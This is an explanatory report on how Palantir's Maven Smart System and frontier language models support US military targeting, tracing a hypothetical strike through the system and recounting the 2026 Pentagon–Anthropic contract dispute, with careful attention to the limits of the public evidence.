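# Frontier AI in military operations and the claim that rivals are racing ahead

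## What military decision support is, and how general-purpose AI entered it

Military decision support is the use of software to give commanders and their staffs information, rankings or options while a person still formally makes the decision. The software can be very simple. In Afghanistan in the months after 11 September 2001, US Marine intelligence officer Drew Cukor kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew the links between them in PowerPoint. Since 2017 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has added AI that recognises objects in images. From late 2024 it also brought in frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time and usually come from commercial laboratories.

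The best-documented example is Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir, which US forces use to combine sensor data and intelligence and to manage targets. They used it in the 2026 war with Iran, but the public record on it is still thin. Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Project Maven, which is behind the platform, has for years been exempt from freedom-of-information requests and that its budget is classified. His article reviews a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, whose hundreds of interviews are now the main source for the project's inner history, and he acknowledges that some of her sources may have given her a curated view. The recollections in the book are much harder to check than the official memos and doctrine, which are open to anyone.

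### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, is the series of steps for finding an object, identifying it, approving an attack, striking and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, divide it into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission and the assessment.

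For a planned attack, this takes days. Staff study how an enemy system, such as an air-defence network, works and propose which parts to attack. Intelligence agencies then vet the evidence. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* also requires staff to validate each target by confirming that it still matters to the objective and that an attack would comply with the law of war. Staff keep a separate no-strike list. The remaining targets go, in order of priority, to the joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation and approves all or part of the list. The resulting order to aircrews normally covers 24 hours of flying, and detailed planning for it begins about 72 hours earlier.

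Some targets appear too late for that process. For these, the Air Force uses a compressed six-step version (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which may have to finish within minutes. The table lists the decisions that the doctrine assigns to people at each step, alongside the software functions described in two sources. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is a study based on interviews with Maven's users and builders. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (CSIS, 2026) is an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

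| Step | What software can contribute | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flags vehicles, people and other objects in video or satellite images | Whether a detection deserves a closer look |
| Fix | Shows radar, video and signals intelligence on one map | Whether the identification and the location are good enough |
| Track | Compares detections over time | Which sensors to divert from other work |
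| Target | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, time to strike and fuel | Whether the attack is lawful, what harm to civilians to expect, and whether to approve it |
| Engage | Passes the order to the firing unit | Whether the target is hostile, and whether to give the order |
| Assess | Stores damage reports and displays new footage | Whether to strike again |

Formally, then, the software only advises at every stage, but its advice still affects what people decide. A person can reject an object that the software has flagged but may never see one that it missed, and a ranked list draws attention to the items at the top. Psychologists call one form of this problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

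The person who decides also varies. The joint force commander can delegate the authority to attack an urgent target to the air commander, who can delegate it further down, but certain sensitive targets need approval from someone above the joint force commander. Speed is the main benefit that officials claim for AI in targeting, but the Air Force warns in the same doctrine that faster decisions carry more risk, because staff have less time to coordinate, choose a suitable weapon and analyse threats.

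### Three settings that public debate confuses

"Military AI" can mean a chatbot that drafts a memo or a drone that picks its own target. Most uses fall into one of three settings, and the consequences of an error differ greatly between them.

Office and staff work covers summarising documents, drafting correspondence, searching regulations and writing code. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal giving military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models, is used mainly for this kind of work. A mistake here usually wastes time or embarrasses someone, although a wrong figure in a staff paper can spread widely before anybody checks it.

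In intelligence and operational planning, decision-support systems sort reports, propose targets, compare courses of action and suggest which unit should act. Probasco classifies Maven Smart System as a decision-support system. People still make the formal decision, but a mistake can contribute to a death.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US military has worked on such weapons, including an aerial drone that selects and fires at targets at sea, in programmes that were sometimes separate from Maven. Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed limits on them for more than a decade without agreeing even on what "autonomy" means, according to Kraus.

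These categories overlap in practice. Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, also includes a language-model tool that helps staff with the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which is office work. Decision support can also come close to autonomy. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the Army's 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, agreed with her that Maven was a weapons system and expected that all of it would eventually become automated. Formally, a human decision separates Maven from an autonomous weapon. How much that decision matters depends on how much time and information the person has, neither of which can be determined from a product description.

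### Project Maven before language models

Maven began because US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some of it went entirely unreviewed. Cukor, by then a colonel at the Pentagon, proposed that AI should review the video first. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. In the demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a certain object came into view, and this won over Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense.

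Work founded the project on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. The project's first task was to "augment or automate" the processing of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, with new software reaching existing military programmes in 90-day rounds. Cukor, whom Work had put in charge, described the aims at a conference that summer, according to the department's news report *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The software would look for 38 classes of object. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three, and said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

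*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which relies on Manson's reporting, says the first algorithms reached the field in December 2017, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. Accounts of how well they worked conflict. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described "frankly incredible success" and strong praise from military intelligence users. Manson's sources told her that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and that even after improvements more than half of its detections were wrong. Both accounts may be true, since intelligence analysts and special operators wanted different things from the software. The later account at least gives a figure, but the data behind it are not public.

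A 2019 raid in Syria shows how a software detection could matter even when a person made the decision. While US special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software picked out a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi's source for the software's role is Manson's book, which first disclosed it seven years after the strike.

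News accounts often misreport how Palantir replaced Google. Google was one of several companies that supplied algorithms in Project Maven's first year. After its employees found out and protested in 2018, the company decided not to renew its contract. It also published principles promising not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that promise less than seven years later. Google's work continued until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using Google's algorithms, with another firm maintaining them, until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and put a stop to it.

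Early users saw Maven's detections in the programs they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor asked several organisations, including Palantir, to build a dedicated display for the detections, the video and other data, and Palantir's prototype became Maven Smart System. Google had supplied software that recognises objects, while Palantir supplied the platform on which people see the detections and act on them, so it is only loosely right to say that Palantir "took over from Google". An explainer published by Newsmax during the Iran war dates Palantir's involvement from 2024, which is six years too late. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reported that a Pentagon notice of May 2023 had already named the company as the only suitable supplier of Maven Smart System.

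The platform also moved Maven from surveillance to targeting. In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps began to test it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised the whole sequence from finding a target to firing live rounds at it. Probasco reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the most efficient US targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The comparison, which officials and journalists have repeated widely, comes from exercises against practice targets. Outsiders cannot reproduce it because Probasco does not say how performance was measured. Her interviewees also said that soldiers noticed the algorithms did worse when the weather changed, and that operators sometimes switched them off.

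Real use followed in 2022, when the corps passed the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine. On some days it sent 70, and on one day 267. That year the Biden administration divided the project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, took the computer-vision models, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System licences and managed the text-processing functions.

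### What language models added

Maven's early algorithms included some text analysis, but they mainly did image recognition. An image-recognition model learns from labelled pictures to find the items on a fixed list. It can mark a truck in a video frame, but it cannot answer questions or read the intelligence report that explains why the truck is there.

Developers train a large language model, or LLM, to produce text, mostly by having it predict how passages from a huge and varied collection of writing continue. Much of a headquarters' work consists of text, such as reports, orders, legal rules and messages from other units, so an LLM has many possible uses there. The same model can summarise a file, rank a list, draft a plan or call other software in response to requests in ordinary language. Suppose an officer wants to know which air-defence units in a district have moved since yesterday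 and what the reports suggest about why. A vision model can help spot the launchers, but an LLM connected to the right databases can give a written answer to the whole question.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that an LLM can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. He said it can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. An anonymous official at the same agency told her that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both figures, but they come only from this official, with no published measurement, and they cover only speed.

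LLMs also make different errors from vision models. When a vision model mistakes a tractor for a tank, an analyst can check the picture. An LLM can hallucinate, or state a falsehood as fact, in the same fluent prose as its correct answers, so the reader has to check the source documents to catch the error.

In 2023 Palantir demonstrated its Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer through which Maven Smart System uses language models. In the demonstration, an analyst in an invented scenario asked an assistant about the battlefield, received proposed courses of action and carried parts of the plan forward in the same window. Real use required a model that could run on classified networks, where few are available. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring Anthropic's model Claude onto those networks, and CSIS describes Anthropic as the first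 frontier company to deploy there. The arrival of frontier models is therefore dated to late 2024, when the partnership was announced, though soldiers may have begun to use Claude inside Maven somewhat later. By 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were publicly disputing the limits on Claude's use.

### Arms race and security dilemma

Rivalry was part of the case for Maven from its first day. Work opened his memo with the need "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He named no country and cited only "numerous studies". A few months later, Cukor said more bluntly that "we are in an AI arms race", but added that it was happening in industry, among the big internet companies.

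In an arms race, two or more rivals increase their military capability in response to one another. Companies competing for customers are not in an arms race in this sense, and neither are two states that modernise their forces at the same time for unrelated reasons.

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe, and the second state arms in response. This can happen even if neither government wants a war, because each can see the other's weapons more easily than its intentions.

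After his return from Ukraine, Donahue described one side of the dilemma to Manson when they discussed automating war: "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." A Chinese general looking at Maven could say the same about the United States.

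## From sensor data to a recommended action

Maven Smart System consists of many programs that share one screen, so it looks like a single product to the officer using it. Some programs recognise objects in images, others search databases or rank aircraft, and a language model now answers requests in plain English. Following one object through the whole sequence makes it easier to tell the programs apart.

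In a hypothetical case, a US drone films a truck at 09:10, parked in a warehouse yard at the edge of a town. The long cylinder on the truck's flatbed may be a rocket launcher or part of a drilling rig.

The public evidence for what would happen next is uneven. The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated object detection, target management and the ranking of aircraft. Most of what outsiders know about the language-model tools comes from unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. Accounts of what Anthropic's model Claude did in the Iran war come from unnamed sources. The evidence for the most automated arrangement, in which a person's approval connects the sensor directly to the weapon, is Palantir's own account.

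### Collecting the feeds

Manson reports that the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026), an Army account of an exercise by the US V Corps, lists satellite data, intercepted signals, drone video and social media posts among the inputs.

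These sources were not built to work together, and analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. The platform converts the data into records of objects such as vehicles, units and buildings, each with a location, a time and links to other records. Palantir calls this structure an ontology. Users see the result on a shared map, where they can switch each source on or off. Aalok Mehta of CSIS described the whole system to Newsmax as "essentially an overlay".

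Much of the time that Maven saves may come from this step. Cukor, Maven's first director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. His figures were an impression, and officials' other figures are just as imprecise. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that month that Maven had replaced "eight or nine" systems. By September the number was "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

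In the invented case, the drone sends its video along with its position and camera angle. Software uses these to calculate the yard's coordinates.

### Detecting the truck and matching it with other intelligence

The image-recognition model processes the video frame by frame, drawing a box around each object it recognises and giving it a label from a fixed list. On the Maven screen, potential targets appear in yellow boxes, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The model can find a truck in an image, but it can't tell from the image alone whether a building is on the no-strike list, so the outlines around no-strike zones depend on people keeping that list up to date.

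Suppose the model labels the truck "launcher". An analyst looks at the frame and agrees, and the label becomes part of the truck's record.

The next step is to match the detection with other intelligence. At 06:40 a listening post picked up a radio of a type that rocket units use. Direction-finding gives an area where the radio probably was, and the yard lies inside it. But the two observations are two and a half hours apart, and a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in that time, so the radio may have been in a different vehicle. The match is weak unless something else supports it, such as a second signal or video of the truck arriving.

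It is hard to establish how much of this matching Maven does automatically. Blanco lists "fusion sheets" among its components and says that the platforms "fuse and analyze" the data. That could mean that software matches the records itself, or only that it displays them side by side for an analyst to compare. The difference matters because a line on the map between the radio and the truck looks the same in both cases.

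### Retrieval: giving the language model something to read

A language model's training ends months before anyone uses it, so its training data contains nothing about a truck spotted this morning. Retrieval solves this by fetching documents for the model to answer from. Software first splits the available reports into passages and indexes them, often by turning each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an officer asks a question, the software finds the passages that best match it and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then answers from those passages, ideally citing each report it used.

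Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It reduces hallucination because the facts are in the model's input, and it lets the reader check the answer. But the model can use only what the search returns. If one report spells the town's name differently and the search misses it, the answer will omit that report without indicating that anything is missing.

The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe a tool called Maven Threads, which lets users analyse documents they upload. The platform restricts data by role and clearance, as Probasco reported before these tools arrived. If these restrictions apply to retrieval, as they presumably must, two officers with different clearances could ask the same question and get different answers.

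For the truck, the officer asks whether rocket units have operated in the district. The search returns two reports. A 14-day-old report says a rocket battery was hiding its vehicles in warehouses, and the other describes the battery's equipment.

### Agents: models that use tools

Simple retrieval involves one search and one answer. An agent is a model that uses tools over several steps, choosing each step based on the last result. The developer gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

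An agent investigating the truck might first request every vehicle detection within five kilometres since midnight and get three records. It might then look for radio signals in the same area, find the one from 06:40, search the reports and draft a summary. Each step depends on the ones before it, so if the first search uses the wrong district, the later searches and the summary will be about the wrong place too.

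Palantir's *AIP Analyst is generally available* (2026) describes a commercial assistant that works in this way. It can search an organisation's ontology, filter and group records and write database queries, and Palantir says that users can follow every step. This shows how the technique works, but it isn't evidence that Maven runs AIP Analyst. For Maven itself, CSIS names Maven Agent Studio, which offers assistants equipped with an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic, which lets staff build language-model functions without writing code. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir also described loading detections from drone sensors into an agent, which then recommended possible next steps.

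In that example, the vision model processes the video, and the language model receives the resulting record, which for the truck would be a line of text giving the label, coordinates and time. Current frontier models can also take in images, but in public descriptions of Maven, they work on detections and documents. A language model used this way cannot tell that the cylinder looks more like a drill, so it reasons from the label "launcher".

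### Summarising and ranking

The language model uses the detection, the radio signal and the two reports to draft a sentence for the target file, saying the truck is "probably part of the rocket battery reported in the district". Language models are best at summaries like this. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant a handbook and a mission report, and it summarised both well. They also asked it which military documents it could usefully summarise, and its list changed for no apparent reason when they asked again on another day. The model behind Copilot dated from 2023, so the test is a poor guide to how current models perform. Inconsistency is still worth testing for, because two officers who ask about the same truck should get the same advice.

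More recently, an American infantry brigade's intelligence section used AI to process more than 25,000 short reports from drones and other sources during ten days of mock battle in April 2026 (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). Language models also helped the brigade send its battalions a first warning of a new mission within half an hour of receiving orders. These figures come from the brigade's commander, who did not say how many of the AI summaries were wrong.

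The public record is much less clear about ranking, the step after summarising. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, relays a Washington Post report in which two unnamed sources said that Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets before the Iran war, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The sources treated Maven and Claude as one system. A language model can copy coordinates from a record but cannot measure them, so they must have come from sensors or existing target files. The ranking could have come from Claude, from a simple formula or from both. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, calls Claude "an additional reasoning layer" within Maven, which doesn't establish how the targets were ranked.

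In the invented case, the truck comes third on a list of 40.

### Proposing an aircraft and a course of action

Stanley demonstrated the next steps at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an unofficial transcript with notes, records the demonstration, and CSIS quotes the central passage. When a user clicks on a detection, it appears on a target board, whose columns track the target from planning through execution to completion. A program called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then compares the available aircraft by time to target, fuel and munitions. In the demonstration, the best match could reach the target in 4 minutes 23 seconds.

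The user can adjust the criteria, which can change the recommendation even if nothing about the truck or the aircraft changes. Suppose a jet scores 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for how well its weapon suits the truck, while an armed drone scores 0.5 and 0.9. If speed counts for 70 percent of the total and the weapon for 30 percent, the jet ranks first, by 0.75 to 0.62. If speed counts for 40 percent and the weapon for 60 percent, the drone ranks first, by 0.74 to 0.60. Maven's real formula may be more complicated, but for any ranking by several criteria, someone must decide how much each one counts.

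Neither CSIS nor Flecto lists expected harm to civilians among the ranking criteria. The map can show where civilians are, but in a town the choice of weapon may determine whether the people in the next building survive. Staff therefore have to estimate this harm separately and may have to overrule the top recommendation.

Stanley called this step "course of action generation", by which he meant choosing an aircraft for one target. The brigade commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that his staff did not use AI to develop courses of action, because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". He meant plans for moving a brigade across terrain against an enemy who reacts. Stanley's task is closer to a sorting problem and may need no language model at all, so Bell's experience does not contradict the demonstration. But it counts against the broader claim, made by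 Palantir and by Maven's former technology chief Sean Batir, that language models can help to develop courses of action in general.

### What the approving officer sees

An officer now has a file about the truck and has to decide what to do. The table shows what might be on the officer's screen, which component produced each item, and how good the evidence is that Maven has that function.

| On the screen | What produced it | Evidence that Maven does this |
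|---|---|---|
| Yellow box marked "launcher", 09:10 | Image-recognition model; an analyst agreed | Pentagon demonstrations and soldiers' accounts |
| Coordinates of the yard | The drone's position and camera angle | For Iran, unnamed sources relayed by A News |
| Radio signal linked to the truck, 06:40 | Listening post; software or an analyst made the link | Blanco names the data types but not the method |
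| "Probably part of the rocket battery" | Language model, from the detection, the signal and two reports | Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe such tools |
| Third of 40 targets | A ranking program, possibly the language model | For Iran, unnamed sources relayed by A News |
| Jet, four minutes away | Asset recommender, with speed counting for most | Stanley's demonstration |
| No blue outline around the yard | No-strike list that staff maintain | Palantir's demonstrations, according to Tom's Hardware |

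Only the yellow box and the coordinates come from the video of the truck. The language model's sentence, the rank and the choice of weapon are all based on the label "launcher". They can look like further evidence for the label, but if the truck is a drilling rig, all three are wrong. An officer who wants to test the label has to go back to the video or ask for another sensor.

If the officer approves, the platform can pass the order on digitally. In one exercise, according to a Department of War news story, a rocket-artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while practising deployment by transport plane. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that the platform could also send a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, leaving the pilot only to confirm by releasing the missile (Rozouvan, *Special Report*). In trials, a soldier on the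 ground approved targets and passed them on with a phone or tablet. A Palantir manager added that customers could decide how far to automate targeting, within the law. Palantir's statements concern the software behind Maven, and some concern European forces, so they do not establish how US units have set up their own version.

### After the strike

After the jet attacks, another drone films the yard. The video goes into the truck's file, and someone has to judge whether the attack worked. The unnamed sources in the Washington Post report said Maven also analysed the results of strikes in Iran. At the end of Stanley's demonstration, according to Flecto's notes, the screen showed "Destroyed >95%, no collateral damage". It is unclear whether the percentage refers to the damage or to the software's confidence.

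In August 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, listed damage assessment among three things the corps had to improve, according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. He gave Maven as a whole a "C".

Even a perfect damage assessment would provide only part of the information needed to judge a strike. Video of a burnt-out truck can confirm that the missile hit it, but may not show whether the cylinder was a launcher or whether anyone was inside the warehouse. If the file records only "destroyed", a strike on a drilling rig mistaken for a launcher counts as a success, and the vision model's developers never learn that the label was wrong.

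### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for what all this achieves is the Scarlet Dragon comparison of about 20 people with the 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Probasco published it in August 2024, after her team had interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. She promised not to attribute quotations to interviewees, and she gives no source for this comparison.

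The exercise began as a test of a fairly narrow task, which Cogbill described as taking in data, using AI to identify potential targets and passing them digitally to a firing unit (MeriTalk, 2024). He also said the digital handover had fallen to less than a minute, C4ISRNET reported. "Matching the performance" of the 2003 cell could therefore refer to the number of targets, the time per target or something else. Probasco gives no figures for wrong identifications or civilian harm, and practice targets are of little use for estimating either.

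The two headcounts may not cover the same work either. The 20 people are those in the targeting cell, but at least 21 companies helped build the software, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The 2003 cell also had older computers, networks and satellites, so two decades of ordinary progress account for some of the difference.

The saving did not come from frontier models either; Probasco's interviews ended nine months before Palantir and Anthropic announced that Claude would go onto classified networks. In his March 2026 talk, Stanley recalled an operations centre at Scarlet Dragon full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides, where AI detections made little difference because staff still passed everything along by hand. He concluded that "the real issue is workflow". If he is right, much of the saving came from putting everyone on the same software rather than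 from image recognition.

A second figure, 1,000 an hour, has changed meaning as people have repeated it. Probasco used it for a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Cogbill used "1,000 decisions an hour" as the name of the corps's regular checks on its algorithms. By March 2026 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was saying that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Producing recommendations is much easier than making decisions. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

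### Technical limits

In its documents, Palantir promises users a "live, synchronized view" of the battlefield. Synchronised means everyone sees the same map, but the information on it can still be old. If the drone leaves at 09:15 and the officer opens the file at 09:45, the screen still shows the truck in the yard, though it may since have driven 20 kilometres away. Old information is harder to notice when a language model combines a 14-day-old report and a five-minute-old detection in one sentence without dates.

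Poor communications links make the problem worse for units near the front, which may lose contact with the data centres that hold the models and the latest records. These units can run smaller models on their own equipment, but it has limited storage and computing power. A speaker quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* said that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story" from the strategic level, where storage and computing power hardly constrain AI.

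The first half of that statement now looks too optimistic. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that computing power was one of the department's biggest challenges (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven's users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. The Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, so it has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones, along with computing equipment in containers for troops in the field.

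The shortage also affects how quickly the models can adapt. An image-recognition model that learned from pictures of desert roads may do worse in snow or forest, or against vehicles it has never seen. Adapting it requires collecting and labeling new images, then retraining and retesting the model. The 18th Airborne Corps did this in 90-day rounds, with people standing over the analysts to check whether each "tank" really was one. Language models need local preparation too. Major Jeffrey Wilson of V Corps told Blanco that AI tools need definitions and data that reflect how a unit operates, and that without them the outputs may be "inconsistent or not actionable". A corps can do that work between exercises in a long war, but a war in a new region may be shorter than one 90-day round, as the 38-day air campaign against Iran was.

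## How commercial models reach military networks, and who sets the limits on their use

A commercial laboratory built the language model inside Maven for all kinds of customers. Before an officer can use it, the Pentagon has to agree on a contract, approve the supplier, install the model on a military network and plan for its replacement. In 2026 a dispute over contract terms led the Pentagon to declare Anthropic, which makes Claude, a risk to national security. The lawsuits that followed made many details of this process public.

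Many of those details are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. Her account of how Claude reached military networks relies heavily on statements by Anthropic's staff. These statements are better evidence than a press release because the government could have disputed them in court and mostly did not, but they cover only one supplier.

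### From contract to classified network

An AI laboratory can sell to the Pentagon directly or through a company whose software contains the model. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, on partner companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also made a two-year agreement directly with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. The partners had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, so contracts between private companies set some of the limits on what soldiers could do with Claude.

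Security approval covers both the company and the computers that run its model. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon rates cloud services on a scale of "Impact Levels". In June 2025 Claude gained approval for Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified information.

The Pentagon runs separate networks for different degrees of secrecy. NIPRNet carries unclassified information and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries classified information, and JWICS carries top-secret material. Both are air-gapped, or isolated from outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. A model on an air-gapped network has to run on computers inside that network, and users' questions stay there too.

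Suppliers also adapt their models for government work. In 2025 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts. It probably could not distinguish a health official's question about a dangerous germ from an attacker's. Anthropic and its partners then arranged for the agency to use Claude in a way that suited its work, and the episode later became evidence in court.

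A model does not change once it is installed. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model with prompts that resemble real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. They give the Pentagon a chance to catch unwanted behaviour, but while a new model waits for approval, a classified network may have an older model than commercial customers do.

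### GenAI.mil

The GenAI.mil portal is for unclassified work, which includes most office work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). That figure is the number of people the Pentagon wanted to reach, not the number who use the portal regularly.

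Google's Gemini was the first model available. The Pentagon planned to add Claude, but the contract dispute prevented it. On 31 August 2026 it added Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that had gone through "months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT Mil all have Level 5 approval. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, file handling and custom assistants for repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms, and the Pentagon promised to add more functions later.

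Officials at a defence conference in September had mixed opinions of the portal. One told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff could not bring him work unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another, who pays for Claude at home, said he could do in 20 minutes with it what took four hours on government systems. He complained that GenAI.mil had no API to let other programs call its models, that he could not build agents, and that the models could not access his inbox.

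His twelvefold difference is one user's estimate, and he may have been comparing different tasks. The complaint about agents also seems to conflict with a July Navy photograph of the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors to build agents, though perhaps only some users had that function. The lack of inbox access is easier to understand, since an assistant that can read and send email can also leak it.

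### Agreements for classified networks, and what they allow

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. They include OpenAI, Google and Oracle, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Oracle is mainly a database and cloud company, so the agreements probably cover computing infrastructure as well as models.

A supplier's public usage policy doesn't reliably show what it forbids the Pentagon to do, because a government contract can replace that policy. Anthropic's contract replaced its public policy with one for Pentagon work. By January 2026 it had fewer restrictions than the policy for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection.

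In his January AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use". In February the Pentagon was pressing four AI companies to let the military use their tools for "all lawful purposes", according to an Axios report that Reuters summarised (LexisNexis' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). OpenAI's position is less clear. Its February agreement with the Pentagon reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was writing about a rival on the day it announced the deal, while the Pentagon was cutting off Anthropic.

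| Supplier | GenAI.mil | Classified networks | Limits on military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Planned, never added | In use before the dispute; the Pentagon began removing it in 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare |
| Google | December 2025 | Agreement in May 2026 | Subject to Hegseth's "any lawful use" order |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Agreement in May 2026 | Subject to the same order; reported "safety layer" |
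| xAI | August 2026 | In use on Maven by September 2026 | Subject to the same order |

A contract that allows "any lawful use" still binds the military to the law and to the Pentagon's own rules on weapons. But the government can change its own rules, and it is usually the first to interpret them. A supplier's usage restriction stays in force until the supplier agrees to drop it or the contract ends.

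### How the dispute with Anthropic began

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Both had applied since the Pentagon first used Claude. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

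Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted Palantir to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). Anthropic called the question routine. The Pentagon and Palantir took it as a sign that they might lose access to Claude, according to Fortune (2026).

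On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to do the opposite by declaring the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

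At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal paperwork on 3 March. Michael had just described Anthropic in a memo as an unacceptable threat, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

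### The arguments on each side

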